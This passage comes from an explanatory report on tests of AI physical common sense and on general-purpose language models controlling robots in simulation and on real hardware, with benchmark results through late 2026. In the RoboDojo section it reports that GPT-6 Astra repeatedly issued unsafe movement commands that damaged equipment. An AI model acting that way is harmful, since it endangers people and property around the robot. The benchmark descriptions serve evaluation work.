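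V-JEPA had no body and learned only from video, yet it was nearly perfect on the simple scenes of the older test. This counts against the strongest form of the view that AI needs a body. V-JEPA did worse with realistic scenes, moving cameras and objects that stayed hidden for longer. Bordes and colleagues suspect that memory is part of the reason. The video models process only 16 to 32 frames at a time, and a model can't detect that a ball has vanished if the frames showing the ball are no longer in its input.

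Newer video models have done a little better. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (June 2026) tests them with probes, small classifiers that learn to tell possible videos from impossible ones using only a model's internal activity. On IntPhys 2, the probes were right about 55% to 68% of the time, whether the model generates video or only analyzes it. None of these figures covers the language models of autumn 2026.

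Surprise is also a rough measure. *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (November 2026) points out that most tests add up the error over large parts of the picture or long stretches of video, so a model may get a pair right because of another difference between the two videos, such as the background. It proposes marking where and when the evidence of the violation appears and measuring the error only there.

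The kind of violation also affects what a test shows. *LeWorldModel* (2026) tested a video model in three simple simulated settings and found that its measured surprise was consistently higher when an object suddenly jumped to a random place than when nothing unusual happened. But a model could detect such a jump by comparing one frame with the next, without any expectation about hidden objects.

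*Probing Where Surprise Happens* also cites a 2025 test in which a model trained on SAYCam, a collection of videos from cameras that babies wore on their heads, did poorly on IntPhys 2. So seeing roughly what a baby sees wasn't enough for that model. This is some encouragement for those who think AI needs a body, because the babies could act and the model only watched. But the babies may also have had inborn expectations about objects.

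Babies also connect sounds with the events that cause them. *Predicting Sight and Sound for Audio-Visual Perception, World Modeling and Intuitive Physics* (2026) therefore introduces pairs of clips that a model can tell apart only by using both picture and sound.

### Predicting what happens next

LeCun favors world models, systems that predict what will happen next. To build one for *V-JEPA 2* (2025), Meta's researchers first trained a network on internet video to predict an abstract summary of the hidden parts of a scene. They then trained a second network on 62 hours of robot recordings to predict how such a summary changes when an arm makes a given movement. The recordings weren't labeled with the task or whether the robot had succeeded.

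The robot uses this model to plan:

1. The system receives a picture of the goal, such as a cup in the gripper, and converts it into a summary $z_{\text{goal}}$. It does the same for the current camera image, which gives $z_0$.
2. It generates many candidate sequences of arm movements.
3. For each sequence $a$, the model predicts the summary $P(z_0, a)$ that would result.
4. The system picks the sequence whose predicted result is closest to the goal:

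$$a^* = \arg\min_a \lVert P(z_0, a) - z_{\text{goal}} \rVert$$

5. The arm starts on that sequence, the camera takes a new image, and the system plans again.

The researchers used this method to pick up and move objects in places that weren't in the training data. They had not trained the model on those tasks, but they gave it the intermediate goals, and it worked out how to reach each one.

V-JEPA 2 could plan real arm movements even though it was close to chance on IntPhys 2. One likely reason is that the tasks need different knowledge. Reaching for a cup in plain view takes good predictions over a short time, whereas the IntPhys 2 videos require a model to keep track of objects it can't see. A low score at spotting impossible events doesn't mean a model lacks the physical knowledge a robot needs for simple jobs.

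V-JEPA 2 learned most of what it knows about motion from video, and needed very little robot data to use that knowledge to control a robot arm. This result best supports a position between the view that AI needs a body and the view that it needs large amounts of robot data. π0 trained on over 10,000 hours of robot data, but it also handled much harder jobs, such as folding laundry.

Video generators are world models of a kind, since they have to predict what happens in the next frame. INSAIT, a Bulgarian research institute, describes a test of them called Physics-IQ, which uses 396 real videos of events such as flowing liquids and colliding objects. The early systems Sora, Runway and VideoPoet produced convincing clips in which things moved wrongly. A clip that looks right to a casual viewer can still be a bad forecast, which matters if a robot uses it to plan.

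### Mazes, hidden food and simple tools

Tests that only show videos don't measure whether a system can use its physical common sense. Researchers who study animals test this directly, for example by putting food behind a barrier. Animal-AI simulates such experiments for AI agents. The agent is a ball in a square arena, and it earns points by reaching green and yellow balls, which stand for food. It may have to go around a transparent wall, remember which barrier the food rolled behind, or push a block to reach the food. The test has 900 tasks in ten levels, from simple food retrieval to tool use. Over 60 teams entered agents in a 2019 competition based on it.

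*A little less conversation, a little more action, please* (Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues, 2024) tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro in this arena. The models received an image and wrote short commands, such as to turn 45 degrees or go forward ten steps. Each model had three attempts at each of 40 tasks that 59 children aged six to ten had already completed.

The language models passed some tasks in the two easiest levels and few in the harder ones. The children did better at every level, although on the hardest levels some of them did as badly as the models. The models never beat the ten best agents from the competition, which had trained in the arena. In a second experiment, showing the models a worked example first made no notable difference overall.

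In 2024, these results seemed to favor the view that AI needs a body, but the models also had a handicap that the children didn't. Each model got one new image only after finishing a set of commands, so if it turned all the way around, it could miss food outside its final view. It could issue commands only 30 times per task. Often a model headed for the food, just missed it and had to turn back. The children could correct their course continuously and learn from one arena to the next, whereas the models started each task fresh. Mecattaf and colleagues acknowledge that on some tasks, the difficulty of steering may have obscured the reasoning they wanted to measure.

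*CheeseBench* (Bugaud, 2026), a newer test, removes most of the guidance. It turns nine classic experiments on rats and mice into maps made of text characters. The experiments include mazes, a box with levers and a chamber where the animal has to move to avoid a shock. The model gets no description of the task and has to find out what earns a reward, as a rat does.

In April 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.7, succeeded in 86.7% of attempts, compared with about 78.9% for rodents and 38% for random moves. The best open model, which anyone can download, reached 68%. The largest improvement was on the radial arm maze. Four of its eight arms contain food, and the animal has to remember which arms it has already visited. The best open model solved it 10% of the time, rodents about 70% of the time, and Opus 4.7 every time.

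Four things weaken the comparison with rodents:

- Bugaud estimated the rodent scores from published studies that used different procedures and measures.
- The models' scores are the best of three ways of drawing the map, with ten attempts at each.
- In the water maze, a rat has to remember where a hidden platform is, but the platform appears as a symbol on the model's map.
- Scientists have written about these mazes for decades, so the models have probably read about how to solve them.

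CheeseBench therefore mostly measures memory and learning from rewards. It involves little physics, because a model reading a text map doesn't have to catch a moving object or judge a surface's grip. On memory and reward learning, its results support the view that general-purpose models will catch up, because the newest models solved problems that weaker ones had failed, without any training for the test.

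### Floor plans and flat-pack furniture

Someone who walks through an apartment can usually sketch how its rooms connect. *Blueprint-Bench* (Petersson, Backlund and colleagues, 2025), from the AI company Andon Labs, tests whether AI models can do this from photographs. Models received about 20 photographs of each of 50 apartments and had to draw a floor plan, with black walls, green doors and a red dot in each room.

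A program compares each drawing with the real plan. Half of the score is the overlap between the connections in the drawing, $A$, and those in the real apartment, $B$:

$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The rest comes from how many doors each room has (20%), how densely connected the rooms are (10%), the number of rooms (10%), the number of doors (5%) and which way the doors face (5%).

The program numbers rooms by size, starting with the largest as room 1, and doesn't identify which one is the kitchen. Suppose an apartment has a living room (1), a bedroom (2), a kitchen (3) and a bathroom (4). Doors connect the living room to the bedroom and the kitchen, and the bedroom to the bathroom, so the connections are 1–2, 1–3 and 2–4. If someone draws every door correctly but makes the kitchen slightly larger than the bedroom, those two rooms swap numbers and the connections become 1–3, 1–2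 and 3–4. Only two of the four distinct connections now match, so $J$ falls from 1 to 0.5.

People who took the test got all the connections right but sometimes misjudged the sizes. Petersson and colleagues thought that a different scoring method would probably widen people's lead over the models.

In September 2025, that lead was already large, and most models' drawings were no better than ones made without seeing any photographs. Agents that could look at their drawings and revise them did no better. A GPT-5 agent never looked at its drawing before submitting it.

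In May 2026, Andon Labs' *Blueprint-Bench 2* replaced the original test. It uses only agents, which can keep notes from one apartment to the next. Scores now run from 0, for the random baseline, to 1, for a perfect plan. Epoch AI's *Blueprint-Bench 2* page notes that scoring follows a fixed formula, with no AI judge. These were some of the scores on the leaderboard in late October 2026:

| | Score |
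|---|---|
| People (12 apartments) | 0.586 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 0.586 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.512 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.497 |
| GPT-5.5, the best model when the test came out | 0.362 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.067 |

In November, reports put GPT-6.2 Astra above the human score.

The human baseline is weak. It covers only 12 of the 50 apartments the models drew, so the comparison depends on whether those 12 were typical. The second version keeps the same six components and weights, so people probably still lose points on connections they got right when they misjudge room sizes. A model that matches the human score may therefore be worse than people at working out which rooms connect.

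The models' progress is more convincing than their tie with humans. The best score rose by about 0.04 a month, and in a little over a year general-purpose models went from near chance to about the human score on a task nobody designed them for. They are unlikely to have memorized the answers, because Andon Labs keeps most of the apartments private. This result supports Isola's side more clearly than any other result on physical knowledge.

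AI systems have also become better at spotting mistakes in furniture assembly. According to gen-ai.news' *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now tell you exactly where you screwed up* (2026), GPT-6 Astra found the mistake in a photo of badly assembled IKEA furniture about 80% of the time in September 2026, on a test tracked by Epoch AI. The best model in November 2025 scored 28%. Astra was still too slow to help someone during assembly.

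Models have had more trouble with videos of furniture assembly than with photos of it. *Flat-Pack Bench* (Chetan, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses multiple-choice questions about real assembly videos, such as which connection came first. People got more than 94% right and the best model about 41%, according to 101.5 The Fox's *AI Is Worse Than Humans At Putting Furniture Together*. The models included GPT-5, which is now well out of date, and the 41% probably is too, given how fast the photo scores rose.

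### Shortcuts and memorized answers

A model can pass a physics test without understanding any physics if the questions contain clues or resemble something it has read. Chetan and colleagues checked for this by replacing the videos in a test with still images. People's accuracy fell by more than half, so common sense and a still image weren't enough to answer the questions.

Pairs of nearly identical videos are another safeguard. In MVPBench, one of the tests on Meta's *Leaderboard* for physical reasoning, the two videos in a pair have opposite correct answers to the same question, so a model that answers from the wording alone gets one of them wrong. IntPhys 2 also uses pairs, and Bordes and colleagues withheld the answers for its held-out set to keep them out of training data.

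Without such safeguards, a high score is hard to interpret. *PhysicsMind* (January 2026) reports model scores from 25%, which is chance, to 85% on questions about levers, balance and inertia. No model led in all three areas. GPT-5 got 70% on both levers and balance, while the smaller o4-mini had the top score on inertia, 85%. This unevenness suggests that the models relied partly on familiar patterns, since someone who understood mechanics would probably do well in all three areas.

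In *QuantiPhy*, Li, Xiang and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate quantities, such as the size or speed of an object in a video, in over 3,300 cases. The answers often sounded plausible but were wrong, because the models relied more on what they remembered about the world than on the video. For instance, a model may answer 50 km/h for a slow-moving car because cars in town usually drive at about that speed. This is a serious weakness for a robot, which has to handle the particular cup in front of it rather than an average one.

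Tests can also make models look worse than they are. Bordes and colleagues found that the wording of the question greatly affected some models' scores, and that most models did worse when they received more frames. In Bugaud's study, the same small model scored from 20% to 57% depending on settings such as how many past steps it could see and how many moves it made at once. A score near chance may reflect a poor interface between the model and the test.

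Even a fair test of what a model knows doesn't show whether it can use that knowledge. Claude Opus 4.6 noticed a trash can but misjudged its position and walked a robot dog into it. To separate a lack of knowledge from trouble using it, Mecattaf and colleagues propose training a language model on simple navigation in the arena until it steers well, then giving it the harder tasks. If it still couldn't find the hidden food, poor steering would not explain the failure.

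## How well language models control robots compared with purpose-built robot models

In the summer of 2026, purpose-built robot models were far better than general-purpose language models at moving a robot arm. By late November, language models held the top two places in a ranking that includes both. Several groups measured this change, and their results seem to conflict unless we account for the date, the model, and the software that connected it to the robot.

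### July: language models need a lot of help

In a study published on July 9, Berman and colleagues tested twelve language models. The arm tests used LIBERO, a set of 40 simulated kitchen tasks such as putting a plate on the stove, and each model tried every task five times. At each step, the model received images of the scene and readings from the gripper's force sensors, and responded with a small movement of the hand. The best model, Claude Mythos Preview, completed 11 of its 200 attempts (5.5%), and some models completed none. MolmoAct, a vision-language-action (VLA) model, did far better on the same tasks by itself.

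Newer models reached and grasped the right object much more often than older ones, so they made progress even on tasks they failed. Much of the difficulty was in judging where things were. Mythos Preview's success rate on ten of the tasks rose from 6% to 32% when it could move a cursor over the gripper's camera image and check what object was under it and how far away that object was. Depth maps and labeled outlines of the objects made little difference, and neither did giving the Claude models more time to reason.

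MolmoAct performed worse on familiar tasks when language models supervised it. The best of these language models helped a little with three new tasks that MolmoAct never completed, but those gains are uncertain because there were only 36 attempts per model on the new tasks.

How often a model used the VLA's movement unchanged helps explain both results. Older Claude models did so about as often when the VLA was failing as when it was competent. Opus 4.5 and 4.6 followed it closely on the familiar tasks and much less on the new ones, which suggests they could tell when it was going wrong. Mythos Preview overruled MolmoAct too often on the familiar tasks but solved more of the new ones than any other model.

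Legged robots were even harder to control, and the humanoid never got up from the floor. Control programs written by the strongest models kept a four-legged robot balanced for nearly two seconds, long enough to show that the balance was stable. But when the robot could also start on its back, Opus 4.6 never got it to stand.

The researchers also tested navigation, where a ready-made policy did the walking and the language model only had to steer. The eleven tasks included finding a table marked with a blue X, getting through a maze, returning to the start after all the markers had vanished, and noticing that something was corrupting the model's commands. Mythos Preview averaged 54 out of 100, and Opus 4.6 about 40.

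Most failures came from losing track of where the robot was. In one task, the model had to plan all its commands in advance from a map of an L-shaped hallway. Mythos Preview did well after a single practice run. On a longer course, neither it nor Opus 4.7 succeeded once after 20 practice runs. On a real robot dog, no model completed a full lap of the office corridors. Grok 4.1 Fast saw the target table reflected in a glass door and sent the dog rushing toward the door until someone stopped it.

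### September: GPT-6 Astra on RoboDojo

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RoboDojo*, introduced a benchmark with 42 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot and 18 tasks on real robots. The simulated tasks fall into five groups:

- Generalization: familiar jobs with new lighting, backgrounds and objects, and up to 25 stray items on the table.
- Memory: jobs that depend on something the robot saw earlier, such as picking the object on a conveyor that matches one that has already gone past.
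- Precision: jobs that leave little room for error.
- Long-horizon: jobs with many steps.
- Open: jobs in which the robot has to work out from words or pictures what to do, such as which of several objects to pick up.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, and within weeks researchers, including several who built RoboDojo, had tested it on the simulated tasks. According to *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, Astra received three camera images and the positions of the grippers, and chose where each gripper should go next, up to 100 times per attempt. Ordinary planning software worked out the joint movements, and no robot model was involved. Astra made 50 attempts at each task, 2,100 in all.

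The table gives its success rates beside those of the two best robot models on the leaderboard and of GPT-5.5, an earlier language model:

| Success rate | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5 (robot model) | GalaxeaVLA (robot model) | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalization | 30.5% | 11.0% | 12.8% | 0% |
| Precision | 4.0% | 16.8% | 20.4% | 0% |
| Long-horizon | 8.3% | 19.5% | 32.3% | 0% |
| Memory | 38.7% | 47.4% | 7.3% | 1.7% |
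| Open | 31.0% | 2.1% | 1.6% | 2.8% |
| **Average** | **22.5%** | **19.3%** | **14.9%** | **0.9%** |

Astra's lead over the robot models comes from two groups of tasks. Without the open tasks, DM0.5 would average 23.7% and Astra 20.4%. The robot models nearly always failed the open tasks, which had no demonstrations of their own to imitate. Astra also had more information, since it received a written description of each task and how it was scored, while the robot models' scores came from the existing leaderboard. The ranking is therefore weak evidence that Astra was the better robot controller overall, but good evidence that it could act on unfamiliar instructions in ways the robot models couldn't.

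The differences on single tasks are much larger than the differences in the averages:

| Task | GPT-6 Astra | Best robot model |
|---|---|---|
| Push a T-shaped block into place | 60% | 0.7% |
| Arrange digits into the largest number | 60% | 4.7% |
| Solve an equation | 40% | 0% |
| Complete a set of mahjong tiles | 0% | 90% |
| Build a tower | 2% | 78.7% |
| Insert tubes into a rack | 0% | 59.3% |
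| Pour liquid into a cup | 4% | 42% |

Astra often seemed to identify what it had to do in the tasks it failed. In one attempt at the mahjong task it picked out the right tile, but it completed none of its 50 attempts. In the tower task it knocked over the existing tower while reaching for the next block.

GPT-5.5 used the same software as GPT-6 Astra but had only about 1/25 of its success rate, so the way the model is connected to the robot can't explain the jump between the two. The connection does affect a model's score, though. *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026) reports a 26.9% success rate for Astra on RoboDojo, while another team using a different set-up got 15.6%. That gap is several times larger than Astra's three-point lead over DM0.5, so the top two could easily have been in the other order.

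Astra could correct itself within an attempt. The researchers tested it on harder versions of eight pick-up problems it had solved. It still solved all eight with the camera images upside down, and three when every movement landed in a random spot, on average 10 cm from the target. In one attempt with its directions reversed, Astra noted that it had forward and backward the wrong way around.

The simulated results didn't carry over safely to real robots. The same researchers started RoboDojo's real-robot tests with Astra but stopped after it repeatedly produced commands for unsafe movements, some of which damaged equipment. Nobody was hurt.

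### The last few millimeters

Robocurve, which tests AI models on real robots, ran a smaller comparison in September. 机器之心's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026) describes the set-up, in which Astra controlled two real arms with three cameras by giving target positions for the grippers. Astra put a red block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts, compared with 8 of 20 for Claude Fable 5.1. It fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in 2 of 20.

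In many of the failures, Astra found the piece, gripped its knob and carried it close to the slot. Placing an object in a bowl can succeed with an error of a centimeter or two, but a slot may allow only a millimeter, and small errors in the arm itself add to the model's own. Once the piece touches the edge, the arm has to adjust by touch to get it in, but Astra waits several seconds between movements.

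Robot models also struggle with precise tasks. 机器之心 notes that Physical Intelligence's general model easily picks up a screwdriver, but needs further trial-and-error practice on the robot to line it up quickly with a tiny screw. Plugging in cables takes similar practice. A company can give its own robot model that practice, whereas users of Astra can only change its instructions and tools.

### October: more time, demonstrations and a partner

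*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) describes the broadest test of Astra, which covered 12 benchmarks. Unlike in earlier tests, Astra could prepare by studying the demonstrations that robot models train on and writing itself notes and helper programs, and it could take up to ten times the usual number of steps.

Under these conditions, Astra succeeded in 81.9% of its attempts on RoboDojo. It often noticed that a grasp had failed, changed its approach and tried again, and the normal limit cut off many attempts that would have worked. This score can't be fairly compared with the published scores of robot models, which come from the normal limit. Astra was also extremely slow, averaging over three hours per attempt.

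Language models improved quickly on the LIBERO kitchen tasks. In July the best one completed 5.5% of them. By October, Astra succeeded in over 97% of attempts on a variant, LIBERO-Long++, within the normal number of steps. Unlike the July models, it had demonstrations to study. Each attempt still took nearly an hour and used about a million tokens, which the team prices at roughly a dollar.

Whether demonstrations help seems to depend on how the model gets them. In September, researchers put a single demonstration in Astra's prompt, taken from a different layout of the same RoboDojo task. Success fell from 22.9% to 17.9% when the example was given as images and positions, and to 12.9% when it was given as text. The October team let Astra go through all the training data in advance and choose what to keep, and success on RoboDojo rose from 15.6% to 29.7%. One likely reason is that a single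 example leads the model to copy positions that are wrong for the new layout, whereas a program written from many examples can adjust to it. That program is little use on different tasks, though, and the team found that the benefit shrank as the tests became less like the demonstrations.

The October team also repeated the experiment of having a language model supervise a VLA, this time with Astra and a version of Physical Intelligence's π0.5 that had trained on RoboDojo:

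| Who controls the robot | Success rate on RoboDojo | Millions of Astra tokens |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 alone | 6.9% | none |
| Astra alone | 15.6% | 2.6 |
| Astra sets subgoals, π0.5 moves without checks | 5.8% | 0.4 |
| Astra checks every movement π0.5 proposes | 23.6% | 7.7 |
| Astra checks four movements at a time | 25.8% | 2.8 |
| Astra alone, after studying demonstrations | 29.7% | 9.6 |
| Astra checks π0.5, after studying demonstrations | 54.2% | 19.3 |

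Setting subgoals for π0.5 to carry out worked no better than using π0.5 alone, so its weakness wasn't planning. Checking movements before the robot made them did help, and checking four at a time required fewer checks and worked slightly better than checking each one.

This result is fairly compatible with Anthropic's from July, although the two seem to point in opposite directions. MolmoAct was already good at its familiar tasks, so a supervisor had more room to hurt its performance than to improve it. π0.5 failed 93% of the time on RoboDojo, which left a lot of room for improvement. Astra is also a stronger supervisor than the models Anthropic tested, but nobody has run both experiments with the same VLA and tasks, so we can't say how much each difference matters. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies*, from September, offers some support, with 48%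 success for Astra and π0.5 together on part of RoboDojo.

The October team then moved to eight real robots, gave Astra no demonstrations and usually limited each attempt to an hour. Results depended much more on the task than on the robot:

| Task | Successes |
|---|---|
| Picking up and placing rigid objects | 17 of 18 |
| Folding cloth (one arm) | 2 of 4 |
| Finding things by driving around a room | 9 of 23 |
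| Inserting a plug (three robots) | 0 of 11 |

Extra attempts were also less useful than in simulation. A real robot can break a part, wear out its motors or trigger a safety stop, and it cannot undo a spill.

One strategy Astra used would be hard to learn from demonstrations. To put a flower in a vase, the robot held the stem from above, which left the mouth of the vase out of view of the camera on that wrist. A one-armed robot dropped the flower beside the vase. On a two-armed robot, Astra pointed the free arm's camera at the vase, then put the flower in. A person steering a robot by hand usually watches the scene directly and has no reason to reposition a camera, so this strategy rarely appears in the training data for robot models.

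In October, Artificial Analysis also began testing language models on real robot arms, in a benchmark called AA-Robotics. By mid-November, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 79, the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol 78 and Claude Fable 5.2 75, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The firm was already adding harder tasks, because OpenAI's and Anthropic's models could do most of the first set.

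### November: knots, T-shirts and a humanoid

量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports that the average success rate on Ember-0, a test by the robot infrastructure company XDOF, rose in two months from 19.6% with GPT-6 Astra to 41.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra. The test has 16 tasks for a real two-armed robot, with 30 attempts at each. XDOF can finish all 480 attempts in a day by running six identical workstations at once. With 480 attempts, the standard error of each average is only about two percentage points, so the improvement can't be luck.

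The gains were spread across the tasks. Success at picking up bread with tongs rose from 10% to 90%. GPT-6.2 Astra also tied a knot in a rope and spread out a T-shirt, which no model had done before. Earlier models had failed all 143 valid attempts at the T-shirt. Cloth and rope are difficult because each pull changes their shape, so the robot has to look and plan again after every movement, and these robots have no sense of touch. GPT-6.2 Astra was also faster, averaging 10.1 seconds per decision compared with 15 seconds for GPT-6 Astra, but that is still far too slow for anything that moves by itself.

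In the simulated humanoid test that Artificial Analysis published on November 25, results varied even more from task to task. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. GPT-6.2 Astra made no mistakes at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding numbers on an abacus or fitting a part onto a cart brought by a conveyor. But almost no dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack, and no model had any laundry in the washing machine at the end.

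Every model walked the humanoid to its goal in every navigation episode, although in July no model could get a humanoid off the floor. A supplied controller most likely handled the balance and the steps, because five practice episodes seem too few for every model to have written a working walking program. Other successful humanoid tests that autumn worked this way. The Galbot team's humanoid beat earlier methods on 13 of 30 simulated tasks with controllers that somebody else had trained, and in the October tests Astra steered a real humanoid through the walking software that came with it. If so, the perfect navigation results are evidence that models can steer a humanoid, but not that they can keep it upright.

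### The Robot Intelligence Index

Each of these tests uses its own tasks, so it is hard to compare a result from one with a result from another. Playground's index, the Robot Intelligence Index, gets around this by rating policies against one another on shared benchmarks, much as chess ratings do for players. If one policy leads another by $D$ points, the odds that it gets the higher score on the same benchmark are

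$$\text{odds} = 10^{D/400}$$

GPT-6.2 Astra was rated 2051 in late November. π0, the best policy in the index in October 2024, was rated about 1250. Each 400 points of lead multiplies the odds by 10, so Astra's lead of about 800 points means odds of about 100 to 1.

These odds measure how likely one policy is to score higher than another, but not the size of the difference. A policy that scored 12 wherever another scored 10 would score higher every time but be only slightly better.

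The index is better at showing the speed of change. A doubling of the odds equals about 120 points, because $400 \times \log_{10} 2 \approx 120$. The leader's odds of beating π0 doubled about every five months for two years, then about every five weeks from September. Robot models also kept improving, but at the old pace, and by late November language models held first and second place. The faster trend could easily slow down, because it is based on less than three months of data and depends heavily on two releases. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra added 281 points within eight days of each other.

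Playground also estimates that on the hardest tasks of RoboDojo-RC, a real-robot benchmark, the leading language model takes about 30 minutes and $115 in tokens per completed task. It finishes only about one attempt in ten, and those figures include the failures, so a single attempt takes about 3 minutes and costs $11.50. Playground projects that if the recent pace of improvement held for a year, the model would finish nine in ten of these tasks at about 3 minutes and $12 each, with the whole saving coming from fewer failures. At the slower two-year pace, it would finish about a quarter.

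### Why did the newest models improve?

Coding agents control robots through programs, so models that code better should also control robots better. Playground found that the ranking of 21 language models by coding skill closely matched their ranking by robot control, with a rank correlation of 0.81, where 1 would be a perfect match.

The newest leading models have higher robot ratings than their coding scores predict. Playground drew a trend line through the 13 models released before October and found GPT-6.2 Astra 382 points above it. By the formula above, that multiplies its odds by about nine. Claude Fable 5.2 was 190 points above the line and GPT-6.2 Sol 237, though Playground has rated Sol on only one robot benchmark. Also accounting for general intelligence scores barely changed the result for Astra. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon stayed close to the line. Its coding scores had improved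 more than Astra's, but its robot rating rose by only 70 points, compared with 317 for Astra.

Other results support this. GPT-6.2 Astra scored no better than GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis's index of coding agents, but the model's success on Ember-0 more than doubled over the same two months, so something other than coding must have improved.

Playground believes the companies have started training their models specifically to use robots. That fits the roboticist Wang Qian's view that OpenAI and Anthropic would need physical data to master the harder tasks. OpenAI clearly has an interest in robots. Williams says the employee who had Astra paint the Golden Gate Bridge works on robotics there, and 机器之心 reports that its chief executive, Sam Altman, has said the company will build humanoids.

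Another possible explanation is that the companies trained their models on other tasks that need spatial skill, such as building 3D models and using a computer screen. OpenAI promoted GPT-6 Astra's 3D modeling at its release, which led people to wonder whether the model could control robots. On Artificial Analysis's test of building interactive 3D scenes, GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 1318, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 1271 and GPT-6.2 Sol with 1259. Playground found the same three models above its trend line. It adjusted for coding and general intelligence but not for spatial skill, so it can't separate the effect of robot training from that of better spatial skill. Playground acknowledges that public results can't yet establish the cause.

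Where GPT-6.2 Astra's extra skill came from matters for Isola's argument that general-purpose models could soon operate any robot. The test results partly support him, because general-purpose models now lead the ranking. But his argument also suggests that robots would get better as a by-product of the models improving at everything else. GPT-6 Astra fits that idea reasonably well. Playground included it when drawing the trend line, and models from that period were typically within 90 to 160 points of the line, so its September results were roughly what a very good coding agent should achieve. GPT-6.2 Astra fits less well. If its extra skill came from 3D modeling and computer use, Isola's idea still holds, since the gain came from general-purpose training. If it came from robot data, the builders of robot models were right that robots need such data, but wrong that it has to go into a separate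 model.

### What robot models still do better

Robot models are still much faster, which gives them the advantage in any work that can't wait.

Purpose-built robot models were also better, at least in September, at tasks that depend on exact contact and for which there are many recordings, such as inserting tubes, stacking a tower and pouring. A robot model can do these tasks without understanding them because it has many successful examples to imitate. But in the RoboDojo results, the same models almost always failed when they had no examples of the task.

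In November, *VICTR* (2026) reported a small trial in which Astra and the robot model π0.5 received the same ten demonstrations of each task. Astra wrote its own program to drive the arms at 30 commands a second, then planned one to three seconds of movement at a time. The demonstrations helped Astra less than they helped π0.5. Astra already planned well, but robot models still moved the arms better.

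Most of this evidence is about GPT-6 Astra, and the advantage in precision may already be shrinking. Playground saw no measurable progress on precision tasks between August 2025 and August 2026, but over the next three months the leader's odds of success on them rose 21-fold. Playground has also tracked five benchmarks since January 2025. At the start of those three months, the leading policy succeeded in at least four attempts out of five on a quarter of their tasks, and by the end it did so on 43% of them. Neither language models nor robot models can yet reliably complete the rest, which is more than half of the tasks.

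## How reliable are AI-driven robots outside the laboratory?

A success rate that wins a benchmark may be far too low for a job. In a benchmark, somebody puts the objects back after a robot fails, but at work a dropped part stays on the floor until the robot or a person deals with it. A robot at work also has to run for hours among objects and in rooms that nobody has prepared for it.

Few companies publish how often their robots fail. Google DeepMind gave success rates for 11 tasks when it released Gemini Robotics 2 in July 2026. Utomo (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2*, looked for similar figures from other companies and found only partial ones from Physical Intelligence and none from Figure, Tesla or Unitree.

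### Google DeepMind's figures

Gemini Robotics 2 is a VLA that controls a humanoid's legs as well as its arms and hands. As Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, explains, it works with ER 2, a newer version of DeepMind's planning model. DeepMind tested the same version of the VLA on three set-ups, two of which used Apollo 2, a humanoid from the robot maker Apptronik:

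| Robot | Task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo 2 with simpler hands | Pick up an object from a shelf | 76.3% |
| | Pick up an object from a table | 68.4% |
| | Pick up an object from the floor | 45.7% |
| Apollo 2 with 22-joint hands | Unscrew a light bulb | 92% |
| | Tie a trash bag | 44% |
| | Seal a ziplock bag | 40% |
| | Screw in a light bulb | 36% |
| | Use a dustpan | 32% |
| Two arms with two-fingered grippers | Insert parts precisely | 89.6% |
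| | Sort varied tools into kits | 78.9% |
| | Pick up and place general objects | 74.2% |

Using the same hand, the robot unscrewed a bulb 92% of the time but screwed one in only 36% of the time. Utomo attributes the difference to the need to keep the bulb aligned while screwing it in, whereas unscrewing tolerates more error. The grippers mostly scored higher than the hands, but on different tasks, so the scores don't show that a gripper would do better at the same job.

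DeepMind also measured how well ER 2 could direct a robot's operator. It scored 74% when the operator was a person controlling the robot remotely and 60% when the operator was a VLA on a real robot. So the VLA's movements account for some of the failures, but ER 2 fell 26 points short of 100% even with a person in control.

In November, DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2.5, which Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, presents as its most capable VLA. DeepMind tested it on more than 200 tasks. According to 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), success rates were 30% to 100% higher than the earlier model's, depending on the type of task, and the robots worked 20% to 30% faster. These are relative gains, so a 100% gain could mean going from 30% to 60%. The article also gives results for single tasks:

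| Task | Earlier model | Gemini Robotics 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up pastries with tongs | 5% | 100% |
| Close a toolbox lid | 0% | 93% |
| Take down a hanging mug and put it on a table | 29% | 75% |
| Untie a ribbon bow | 0% | 70% |
| Hang up a cardigan | 0% | 62% |
| Sweep trash into a dustpan | 0% | 52% |
| Fold trousers | 0% | 40% |

Success rates more than doubled on all of these tasks, so the tasks aren't typical of the 200. The two releases are also hard to compare. Gemini Robotics 2 succeeded at a dustpan task 32% of the time in July, but the earlier model in the November comparison scored 0% on a dustpan task, so either the model or the test must have been different. Google DeepMind advertises "human-level dexterity" on its *Gemini Robotics 2.5* product page, which is hard to reconcile with a 40% success rate at folding trousers.

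### Sorting parts at Mercedes-Benz

DeepMind's best evidence from outside the laboratory is a trial with Apptronik and Mercedes-Benz at car plants in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) describes how the Apollo 2 robot took loose metal brackets from a bin and put them in the right containers, in the order in which the cars came down the line. An ER model kept track of the job, and Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands. The robot succeeded 96% of the time. Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, said the model improved a lot in a few weeks of extra training and got only slightly worse when it moved to the real production line, according to 智东西.

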